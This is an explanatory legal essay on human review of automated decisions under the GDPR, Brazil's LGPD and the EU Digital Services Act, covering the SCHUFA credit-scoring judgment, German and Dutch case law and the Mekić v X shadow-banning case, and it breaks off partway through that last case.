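# Human review of automated decisions under the GDPR, Brazil's LGPD and the Digital Services Act

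## The three laws and where their rules on automated decisions come from

Companies and public bodies use software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which applicants get a job interview and whose post is removed from a social network. These are automated decisions, whether the software follows fixed rules written by a programmer or applies a model that learned patterns from past cases. Three laws give people some recourse against them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) are European Union laws, and the LGPD, known by its Portuguese initials, is Brazil's general data protection law. The three laws bind different organisations, and they differ most on whether a human ever has to look at the case.

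Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her bank's website. Software scores the application from her income and payment history, and a few seconds later the site shows a refusal that no employee has seen. In the EU, she can demand that someone at the bank review the decision, and she can tell that person what the software missed and contest the refusal. In Brazil, she can demand a review and the criteria behind the refusal, but the bank may use software for the review too. The DSA doesn't apply to her loan because it deals with online content, not credit. If a video site deleted her recordings or closed her account, the DSA would require the site to explain why and, unless it was a small business, to handle her complaint under the supervision of qualified staff.

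In data protection law, the applicant is the *data subject*, the person the data are about. The bank is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The software is *profiling* her when it uses her data to evaluate or predict something about her, such as whether she will repay.

The DSA uses its own terms. A *hosting provider* stores information that its users supply. Recital 50, reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives file storage, web hosting and paste bins as examples. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, which explain the law but are not binding. An *online platform* is a hosting provider that also spreads users' information to the public, as a social network does. A private cloud drive is therefore a hosting provider but not an online platform.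 All hosting providers must give reasons when they restrict a user, but only platforms must run a complaint system.

Much of what the applicant and the video maker can demand falls under due process, an idea from the law of courts and public administration. A person who faces a decision should be told about it and the reasons for it, and should have a chance to respond to somebody who can still change the result. This last requirement is the hardest to meet when decisions are automated. If a bank employee reads the applicant's letter but has no power to override the score, the applicant has had a hearing in form only. *Meaningful human involvement* therefore means participation by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result.

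*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes European data protection as a body of law about whether organisations use data fairly and with due process. Holding private firms to this standard was unusual. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) compared the EU's first rule on automated decisions to the administrative law that governs public offices. He expected the rule to matter more in the private sector, since people in many countries could already appeal against a government office's decisions but had no such right against a bank.

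### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule began in France, where parliament adopted the final text of the law on computing, files and liberties on 21 December 1977. The law is dated 6 January 1978. Its first article, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), requires that computing serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. Article 2 concerned decisions that involve a judgement of someone's conduct. Administrations and private bodies could not make such a decision on the sole basis of automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The rule for courts omitted the word "sole", so a judge could not base a ruling on such processing at all. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

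Bygrave counted less than a handful of countries that had copied this before 1995, among them Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. It spread through an EU project with a largely economic motive. Hoofnagle and colleagues recount that by 1990 the European Commission worried that differences between national data protection laws would hinder trade between member states. It proposed a directive, a type of EU law that each member state must write into its own legislation. The Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) describes the free movement of data as the aim and a high level of protection as the means.

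The provision on automated decisions changed from draft to draft, and Bygrave reproduces the versions. The 1990 draft stayed close to the French text and referred to the assessment of conduct and a person's "profile or personality". In 1992 the Commission limited the right to decisions "adversely affecting" the person. The final Data Protection Directive of 1995 dropped that phrase. Its Article 15 covered decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected someone, and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

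The Commission gave two reasons in the memoranda that came with its drafts. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose "the capacity to influence decision-making processes" when an institution decides on their "data shadow" alone. Article 3 of the French law had already turned this wish to contest decisions into a right. In 1992 the Commission added that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result, which has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility.

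Commentators often give dignity as the main reason, but it appears in neither passage. Bygrave inferred it from them. He argued that people suffer a kind of alienation when their data image takes their place, and that being judged by a machine could in some circumstances be insulting enough to trigger Article 15. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, also approached the history of these rules through dignity. The inference seems fair because the French law of 1978 began with human identity, but the EU drafting papers support it less than the other two reasons.

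The fear that people would defer to machines later led to human review as a remedy. But if people tend to follow a machine's output even against other evidence, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*, the employee who reviews a refused loan may follow it too. The Commission does not seem to have pursued this problem in 1992, though it did consider lending. In its view, a lender could approve loans on a score alone, but if the score was negative, the lender had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by withholding the final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

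Article 15 was then hardly used for two decades. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, looked for case law on it and found none. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) found a little in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a study for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. In 1998 France's Cour de cassation held that the article did not cover computer statistics used in a criminal case to compare a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues. In January 2018 the Italian regulator applied Italy's version of the rule to a car-sharing company that set personalised rates, and fined it €60,000.

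Bygrave had predicted something like this. He called the right "a house of cards" because it depended on several conditions and did not apply if any one of them failed. Even when all were met, on his reading, the controller had to review its criteria critically but had no duty to change them. Hoofnagle and colleagues argue instead that few companies complied with the Directive at all because the fines were paltry. Low fines weakened every article of the Directive, so it is hard to tell how much of the neglect of Article 15 came from its wording.

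The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018, with much heavier fines than before. As a regulation, it binds organisations directly. Member states had turned Article 15 of the Directive into quite different national rules. Belgium had banned solely automated decisions of this kind, while Sweden had let people opt out of them. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced these versions with a single text. It also changed the substance, not always in the individual's favour. Under the Directive, only a contract or a law could justify full automation, and the GDPR added the person's explicit consent. But the decision no longer has to involve an evaluation of personal aspects, so Article 22 can apply where there is no profiling. The GDPR also made human intervention and the right to contest the decision part of a compulsory minimum, whereas the Directive had only given arrangements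 that let people put their point of view as an example of a safeguard. Recital 71 adds concerns about errors in the data and discriminatory effects, which the Commission's early memoranda had hardly touched.

People have used Article 22 of the GDPR more than the article it replaced. By April 2022, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna had collected more than 70 rulings, enforcement decisions and pieces of guidance on automated decisions, including 19 court rulings, although some of these relied on other parts of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in 2023, in the SCHUFA case on credit scoring.

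The wording of Article 22 may still change. The Commission's proposed package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would have altered it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop those changes. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that negotiations between the EU institutions come next. The 2016 text remains in force until a new law is adopted.

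### What the LGPD and the DSA set out to fix

Brazil adopted the LGPD in August 2018, three months after the GDPR began to apply. Until then, the country's rules on personal data were spread across consumer, credit and internet statutes. The LGPD is a general law that covers both companies and public bodies. Its aim on automated decisions is similar to that of the European rules. Article 20 specifically covers decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality, which is almost the same wording as in the French law of 1978.

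The DSA, which the EU adopted in October 2022, deals with a different kind of power, that of hosting providers to decide what people may publish. Providers need an orderly way to handle reports of illegal content, but they may remove a post wrongly, and the user may never learn why. The recitals that Hannes Snellman reprints refer to "unfair or arbitrary outcomes", to restrictions imposed "exclusively by automated means", and to the damage that these can do to freedom of expression. Recital 55 also describes shadow banning, in which a provider blocks or hides a user without the user's knowledge. Users cannot contest a restriction they do not know about, which is a good reason for a law on content moderation to start by requiring providers to notify users and give reasons.

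### The wording of the four provisions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives data subjects a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions. It covers decisions that rest "solely on automated processing", whether or not this involves profiling, and that have legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Below, *significant effect* means either kind of effect. A decision is *solely automated* if no human was involved in a way that could really change the result.

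Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations: where they are necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises them, and where the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" and the chance to express a view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. This is probably why the Irish Data Protection Commission says only that safeguards "may include" human intervention in its public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The refused loan normally falls under contract or consent, where the controller must offer human intervention.

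Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD lets data subjects request a review of any decision that affects their interests and that the controller made "solely on the basis of automated processing" of personal data (quoted from the English translation, *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*). On request, the controller must also provide "clear and adequate information" about its criteria and procedures, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If it withholds information on that ground, the data protection agency, the ANPD, may audit the processing for discrimination. The article does not require a human reviewer, because a presidential veto in 2019 removed the paragraph containing that requirement.

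The DSA covers explanation and human involvement in separate articles. Article 17 requires a hosting provider to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a user's content, payments or account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. This duty applies whether a moderator or a program imposed the restriction. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground and the ways to seek redress. Where applicable, it must also include "information on the use made of automated means in taking the decision".

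Article 17 of the Digital Services Act does not itself require human review. *Statement of reasons*, by the compliance firm Prighter, reproduces the whole article, and no paragraph of it contains such a duty. A hosting provider could use software both to delete a post and to write an accurate and specific explanation, and still comply.

The Digital Services Act's requirement for human involvement is in Article 20(6) and applies only once a user complains. An online platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

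| Provision | Who is bound | What triggers the right | Must a human take part? | At which moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Controllers, public and private | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | Yes, on request, if the decision rests on contract or explicit consent; if a law authorises it, that law sets the safeguards | After the software has decided, when the person asks |
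| LGPD Article 20 | Controllers, public and private | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | No; the person has a right to a review, but not to a human reviewer | After the decision, when the person asks |
| DSA Article 17 | All hosting providers | A restriction of content, payments, service or account for illegality or breach of terms, whether or not software decided | No; the provider owes a statement of reasons | At the latest when the restriction begins |
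| DSA Article 20(6) | Online platforms, except most micro and small enterprises | A complaint against the platform's decision | Yes; qualified staff must supervise | When the platform decides the complaint |

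## When a decision counts as solely automated

A loan applicant can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR to challenge a bank's refusal only if software made the decision on its own. If a bank employee took a real part in it, she loses the right to human intervention and the right to contest the refusal under that article. She can still ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected, because those rights don't depend on how the bank decided. Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank therefore has a reason to have a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal and describe the result as a human decision, so that it can avoid offering real human review.

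Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this sort of reassurance to greenwashing. They think the vast majority of AI systems in use have some human role and so fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. They offer no count, but if they are roughly right, most disputes are settled by whether the decision was solely automated, before anyone asks whether it was fair. They also point out that a law which exempts systems with a human role gives suppliers a reason to mention a human and stay vague about what that person does.

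### What the human has to do

The Article 29 Working Party, in which the national data protection authorities cooperated until 2018, issued guidelines on automated decisions shortly before the GDPR began to apply. The Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must have access to all the relevant data and consider them. The UK has since put a requirement of meaningful human involvement into statute.

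A bank can meet only some of these conditions. A junior clerk may read the whole file and spot a mistake but have no permission to approve the loan, while a senior credit officer may have permission but see only a number and a red bar on the screen. Formal authority may also have little practical effect, for instance if managers demand a written justification for every override but none for a confirmation.

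Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why human involvement alone is not enough by looking at what the human causes. They define a person as "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and compare this role to a gate. A person "on the loop" is more like a switch, because the process runs by default but the person can stop it or change its output. A clerk whose sign-off is compulsory is a gate, even if the click is routine, so the clerk can be necessary for every refusal and still never correct one. Oversight in their sense requires the capacity, information and authority to intervene effectively, and being a required step in the process provides none of these.

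Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as a demand for a human in the loop. The regulators' further conditions are needed because otherwise a clerk who merely clicks through the decisions would meet that demand. Auditing the system afterwards does not make its decisions human either. An employee who reviews last week's refusals can improve the settings for next week, but those refusals have already taken effect. It would be different if the bank held its refusals back until the employee had checked them.

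Even an employee with enough authority, time and information may defer to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that automation bias can matter a great deal where the law presumes that a human made the decision but the machine in fact steered it. Experiments can measure how often reviewers defer, but a court will rarely have any on the particular office involved, so it has to rely on what the organisation can show about its staff.

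The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. It argued that employees in a specialised risk team had made the decisions, and in 2021 a lower court had accepted its explanation that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Court of Appeal considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had and had not given the drivers a hearing before dismissing them.

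By Uber's account, its staff had authority, since they could have left an account open. Uber failed to prove that they were competent. They also decided without the driver's explanation, which was relevant data, and Uber's evidence did not convince the court that they had really weighed each case. The number of employees involved did not help Uber, and it is hard to see why it should, since two employees who defer to the same fraud signal add no more scrutiny than one. The court also held the gaps in the evidence against Uber, which was the only party that knew what its staff had done.

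In Ola's case, fraud probability scores and earnings profiles influenced the allocation of rides. The Court of Appeal treated this as automated decision-making too. Sham human review was less of an issue here, because a platform has to allocate rides within seconds and nobody has time to consider each one.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In both Dutch cases, a single company ran the software and made the decision. Lending often involves two companies. One calculates a score, the other uses it to accept or refuse the applicant, and each can say that the other made the real decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21.

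SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a person's score by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. OQ, the applicant in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score, which Nathan Genicot gives as 85.96% in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

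The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already a solely automated decision under Article 22(1).

The CJEU split Article 22(1) into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", so the court pointed to recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that the term is broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay. It found the "solely" condition met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question described the calculation as automated. At this step, it did not consider what the bank's employees did with the score.

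The CJEU considered the bank's reliance on the score when assessing whether the score had a significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The bank therefore "draws strongly" on the score, and the score significantly affects the applicant. From this the CJEU concluded that where a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22. Genicot finds this order curious, since one would expect the court to use the bank's behaviour to show that the score is a decision rather than that it has a significant effect. German and Austrian courts later built on this point.

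The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have decided anything. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

After the judgment, an agency whose score plays this role can no longer call it a mere preparatory step. The CJEU reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects. The agency must therefore have one of the justifications in Article 22(2), provide the accompanying safeguards, and explain the logic of the score when the applicant asks. Article 22 may also apply to the lender, because its own refusal may be solely automated.

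The company that has the explanation now provides it, which is a clear improvement. Human intervention fits this arrangement less well, because an employee at SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan.

Under the judgment, whether the agency made a decision depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score, so nominal sign-off by a clerk who confirms every low score does not help the agency's defence. If anything, the clerk's record is evidence that the score was decisive.

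### Is the test too vague or too wide?

cep, a think tank that works on EU policy, objected that the judgment leaves open when a score's user no longer "draws strongly" on it and how anyone is to prove this. Genicot, who welcomes the result, notes that the same score can count as a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion but not when another treats it as one factor among several, although SCHUFA did exactly the same thing in both cases. A credit agency must also give people certain information before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how banks, landlords, employers or insurers will use the score.

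The reasoning is vague, and it extends well beyond credit to any score or profile that one organisation produces and another relies on. Genicot suggests removing the uncertainty by treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. His proposal would make the rule easier to apply, but Article 22 would then also cover scores that nobody acted on.

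The CJEU's argument about circumvention is a good answer to the objection that its test is too broad, because a narrower test would let any company avoid Article 22 by buying its decisions from another company. The objection about advance knowledge is harder to answer, at least for the notices that an agency must give beforehand. Still, agencies sell scores under contracts and can ask their customers how they use them. Once an applicant has been refused, there is also a particular decision to investigate. But she has no access to the bank's files, so if she had to prove what happened inside the bank, even a perfectly clear test could be useless to her.

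### Who has to prove that the score was decisive

German courts disagreed for almost three years about whether scoring counts as an automated decision. The published headings of two Bavarian rulings, issued eight weeks apart in 2025, contradict each other. LG Bayreuth, a regional court, treated scoring as an automated decision in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). It presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it, unless the agency proves otherwise. OLG Nürnberg, a higher court, held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility or abstract danger of influence is not enough to make scoring an automated decision.

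PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* found the same split elsewhere. Regional courts tended to side with applicants. The Leipzig court required only an abstract risk that a score would be decisive, and the Bayreuth court awarded €3,000 in damages for several violations. Higher regional courts required specific proof about the individual refusal. They reasoned that, because German law also requires lenders to consider income and assets, the score could not simply be presumed decisive.

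On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, took a middle position. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. In 2023 a man received a letter with a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months. For enquiries by the same bank, the probability that he would meet his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to explain more and considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed him.

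The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed on that last point. It accepted that calculating the score is a decision, even before the agency sends the score to anyone. But the score has a significant effect only if a third party relies on it decisively when concluding, carrying out or ending a contract. SCHUFA says it calculates one of the man's scores, the "base score", purely for his information. If that is true, the base score falls outside Article 22.

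The applicant still bears the burden of proof, but the Bundesgerichtshof made it much lighter. He has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and the agency has to cast doubt on that presumption. Citing the bank's legal duty to assess creditworthiness independently is not enough, because such a duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same reasoning applies to an internal rule that allows clerks to overrule the score if they never do so.

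Four cases have to go back to Dresden after the judgment, ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) compares the presumption to lightning and thunder, because when a refusal immediately follows the agency's score, the court presumes that the score caused it. Hubrig approves of this part of the judgment but criticises the rest, because people who only want to know how a machine rates them get no deeper explanation until they have lost a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, this reduces a right to control one's data to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

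Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), had made the same distinction in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court found that a bad score *could* lead to automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court overturned the ruling because nobody had established that the company made a concrete decision about him, let alone what the score contributed to it. The German presumption would not have supplied the missing finding of a decision, since it too requires an actual unfavourable decision.

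Together, the two courts make the SCHUFA test narrower, because an abstract risk is no longer enough, and easier to use, because a refused applicant in Germany doesn't need the bank's internal memos. The original dispute seems to have gone the applicant's way as well. PPC Land, a news site on marketing and data law, reported that in November 2025 the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had not adequately explained a score of 85.96%, the same as OQ's, and required the data protection authority to act.

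### Germany's new law on scoring

Germany has exempted certain scores from the right under Article 22(1), even when they count as solely automated decisions. The exemption is in section 37a of its federal data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge*, 2026). It covers scores that predict a person's behaviour, when a company uses them to decide about a contract, and credit agency scores that include information about debts. Agencies may not calculate such scores from a person's name, age, sex, address, use of social networks or bank account movements, among other data, and may not score minors.

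Anyone can ask the agency for the criteria it used, the weights of the most important ones and the recipients of the score, even without having been refused. This appears to meet much of Hubrig's complaint for German scores. The person can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide. This right applies against the controller responsible for the decision, which may well be the bank, so it helps with the problem that SCHUFA's staff cannot grant loans. The provision also omits the word "solely". If courts read it literally, an applicant in Germany could get a human decision even after a clerk has clicked "confirm".

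This may not settle matters. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, complained in February that a draft still failed to create legal certainty. In 2023 the CJEU warned that a national law of this kind must respect the GDPR's general principles and cannot fix in advance the balance between the company's interests and the individual's. In any case, the new section does not change the meaning of "solely" in Article 22, which other member states still have to apply.

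### One score, three lenders

Suppose three lenders buy the same credit score from the same agency and treat the same values as poor. The first lender's software refuses every applicant below the cut-off. The second lender's software proposes a refusal, and an employee confirms it within seconds. The third lender gives the whole file to a loan officer, who can approve the loan despite a poor score. The table classifies each lender's refusal separately from the agency's score because they are separate questions after the SCHUFA judgment. It shows only whether Article 22 applies, and a decision covered by that article may still be lawful.

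| Use of the score | The lender's refusal | The agency's score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | Solely automated | A decision under Article 22 |
| Sign-off in seconds | Solely automated, unless the lender can show real influence | A decision under Article 22 |
| Full file review | A human decision | Normally no decision under Article 22, unless it is decisive in practice |

If the refusal is automatic, the applicant clearly has a claim against both companies. Suppose instead that the employee sees the score and the proposed refusal, and signs off in eight seconds. Nobody can consider payslips and an applicant's payment history in that time, so the lender fails the regulators' test even if the employee is well trained and has every permission. If a court did accept the sign-off as human involvement, the applicant would still have her claim against the agency, because the lender draws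 strongly on the score.

The effect of a full review also depends on the facts. The officer might read everything, ask the applicant about an old debt and write down reasons. But if the officer sees a poor score before opening the file, it may influence how they read the rest. Baum and Laux treat this influence as separate from the officer's causal role. Two people can hold the same position in a process even if only one of them forms a judgement independently of the machine's. A lender could test for this influence by having its officers record a provisional view before they see the score.

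The time reviewers spend on each case is useful mainly as evidence against a lender, because a few seconds is too short for real consideration, but even twenty minutes doesn't prove that it took place. If the lender keeps no logs, an investigator can divide the review team's working hours by the number of refusals to find the most time reviewers could have spent on each one, on average.

Override rates are more informative but easy to misread, because the rate that matters is the one among people whom the machine would refuse. Suppose the lender with full review receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them with poor scores. Its officers refuse 500 people with good scores, for example because of low income, and approve two with poor scores. They have departed from the score in 502 cases, about 5%, which the lender might present as proof of independent judgement. But they refused 998 of the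 1,000 people with poor scores, which is the pattern that persuaded the CJEU in SCHUFA.

Even a rate close to zero is not conclusive. The score may be right nearly every time, or the 998 may also have had incomes too low for a loan. If most people with similar incomes and debts but good scores got loans, the score made the difference. The lender could also slip test files with an obvious mistake, such as another person's debt, into the normal workload and count how many its employees catch. This test comes closest to answering the legal question of whether the human could and would have reached a different result.

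PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to stay outside Article 22 to document any human involvement and how much weight they give to the score and to other criteria. This is sensible, but after the Bundesgerichtshof's remarks on banks' legal duties, a court should give more weight to logs of what staff did than to a document describing what the lender intended.

### "Solely" in Brazil

Article 20 of the LGPD names credit profiles, so on its plain wording an agency that calculates a score is arguably making a decision. A Brazilian court might therefore not need to consider the lender's behaviour, which the CJEU relied on. The applicant would still have to show that the decision affects her interests.

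The wording is less clear about partial human involvement. The ANPD consulted on automated decisions and summarised the 124 contributions in a technical note in May 2025. Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* reports that many contributors wanted human review, where the law requires it, to be meaningful rather than symbolic. Several added that the reviewer must be able to understand the automated decision's logic and reverse the decision if necessary.

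These comments concern review after the decision, so they don't settle how much a human must do beforehand to take the decision out of Article 20. A summary of contributions also isn't binding. But if a reviewer who cannot change anything adds nothing to a review, the same should be true of a clerk who handles the original decision without the power to change it.

Whether a decision counts as solely automated matters a great deal to Brazilian applicants, because the LGPD doesn't guarantee them a human reviewer. If a clerk's click were enough to make a refusal count as a human decision, an applicant would lose even her right under Article 20 to have software review her case, and no person would ever have considered it.

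## Which effects on a person bring a decision within the laws

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a solely automated decision only if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. This excludes small decisions for which a right to human intervention would be absurd, such as which emails go to the spam folder or which shoes a shop's website displays first. The LGPD sets a lower threshold and the DSA sets none, so the same decision can fall within one law and outside another.

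### The GDPR's two kinds of effect

The GDPR defines neither kind of effect, so lawyers mostly rely on the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines. A decision has a *legal effect* if it changes someone's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. The Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit that the law provides, and refusing to admit someone to a country.

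Refusing someone a loan or a job usually has no legal effect in this sense, because nobody has a right to either. The words "similarly significantly" cover such decisions, whose practical consequences can matter as much as a change in rights. According to the Working Party, the effect must be great or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must have the potential to considerably affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent effect on the person, or, at the extreme, to exclude or discriminate against them.

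This definition is loose, because almost every advert is meant to change somebody's choices and "deserve attention" is barely a test. In practice, the examples are more useful.

Credit and hiring decisions are the clearest cases, since recital 71 of the GDPR gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The SCHUFA judgment extended this to a credit score on which a lender draws strongly. The same reasoning should apply to hiring software that only ranks people. If a recruiter reads only the first 20 of 200 ranked applications, the other 180 applicants have no more chance of the job than if they had been formally rejected.

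The Working Party thought that a price based on personal data could have a significant effect if it was so high that it effectively barred someone from a product or service. A car insurance quote that a commuter cannot afford might qualify, but a taxi fare that is two euros higher normally would not.

Targeted advertising usually falls below the threshold. The Working Party's example is an online fashion shop that advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. The Working Party said that some advertising can meet the threshold, depending on how intrusively the company tracks people, what they expect, how it delivers the advert and whether it exploits a known weakness. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans may take one out and go further into debt.

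Adverts that people never see are a problem for this approach. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers simulated internet users who declared themselves male or female. The "men" received Google adverts from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries more often than the "women" did. A woman who misses one such advert has no way of knowing that she missed it, and can hardly show that missing it affected her significantly.

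Uber drivers had a similar difficulty in 2021, when they challenged the automated matching of drivers with passengers. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the Amsterdam court found the drivers had not adequately explained why the matching had a legal or significant effect. Losing one ride costs a driver a few euros, but thousands of these decisions determine the driver's annual earnings. It seems more sensible to assess the decisions together, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal treated Ola's ride allocation as falling under Article 22.

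### Any interest in Brazil, a list in the DSA

Article 20 of the LGPD, in its English translation, covers solely automated decisions "affecting his/her interests", with no qualifier such as "significantly". It names personal, professional, consumer and credit profiles only as examples, so other decisions can qualify.

Article 20 of the LGPD is worded more broadly than Article 22 of the GDPR in two ways. A minor disadvantage may be enough, and creating a profile can itself be the decision. If a European shop's software labels a customer an impulsive buyer, that is profiling, but Article 22 does not apply until a decision with a significant effect follows. In Brazil, the label arguably counts as a decision as soon as it defines her consumer profile. On this reading, Article 20 could cover targeted advertising, although a court might still ask which of the customer's interests the advertising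 affected.

The DSA doesn't use a general test of this kind. Article 17 lists four groups of restrictions for which a hosting provider owes a statement of reasons:

- restrictions on the visibility of specific content, including removal, blocked access and demotion (showing it lower down or to fewer people)
- suspending, ending or otherwise restricting payments
- suspending or ending all or part of the service
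- suspending or closing the account

A provider must explain its decision whether it demotes a holiday photo or closes an account that supports a family. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, recounts that the Commission had proposed to cover only decisions to remove content or disable access to it, and that the Parliament and the Council found this too narrow. Husovec has some sympathy for grading the procedural rights by severity, with more protection for someone who loses an account than for someone whose post gets a label.

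Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies only when a provider acts because content is illegal or breaches the provider's terms. If a post is shown lower in the feed because another user paid for prominence, the provider does not have to explain this to the post's author.

The list is difficult to apply to demotion, since almost any change to a feed makes some posts less visible. Husovec finds the likely answer in the words "specific items of information". On this reading, a platform that imports a blacklist of particular items must explain itself to each user affected, while one that lowers the ranking of violent content in general owes only a general disclosure to the public. The distinction is workable in principle, but a user whose audience shrinks cannot tell which of the two has happened. Warning labels are also disputed. Most companies treat them as outside Article 17 unless the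 platform also restricts the content, for example by blurring an image, but Husovec found that Facebook reported labels as visibility restrictions.

### Danny Mekić against X

In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied both the GDPR and the DSA to a hidden restriction on an account on X, formerly Twitter. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) describes the user, Danny Mekić, as a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student. He had been on X since 2008 and paid for a premium account. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for images of child abuse. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection software flagged it and restricted his whole account.

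For the next few days, X left his account out of search suggestions and hid his posts from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X did this without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning, and he learned of it from other users who could not find him. When he complained, he got a standard reply that a specialist would look at his request. On 16 October X reviewed the case, concluded that the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. It was January 2024 before he received an explanation that identified the post. In a November 2023 email, X had written that it had safeguards to avoid restricting journalists and researchers in this way.

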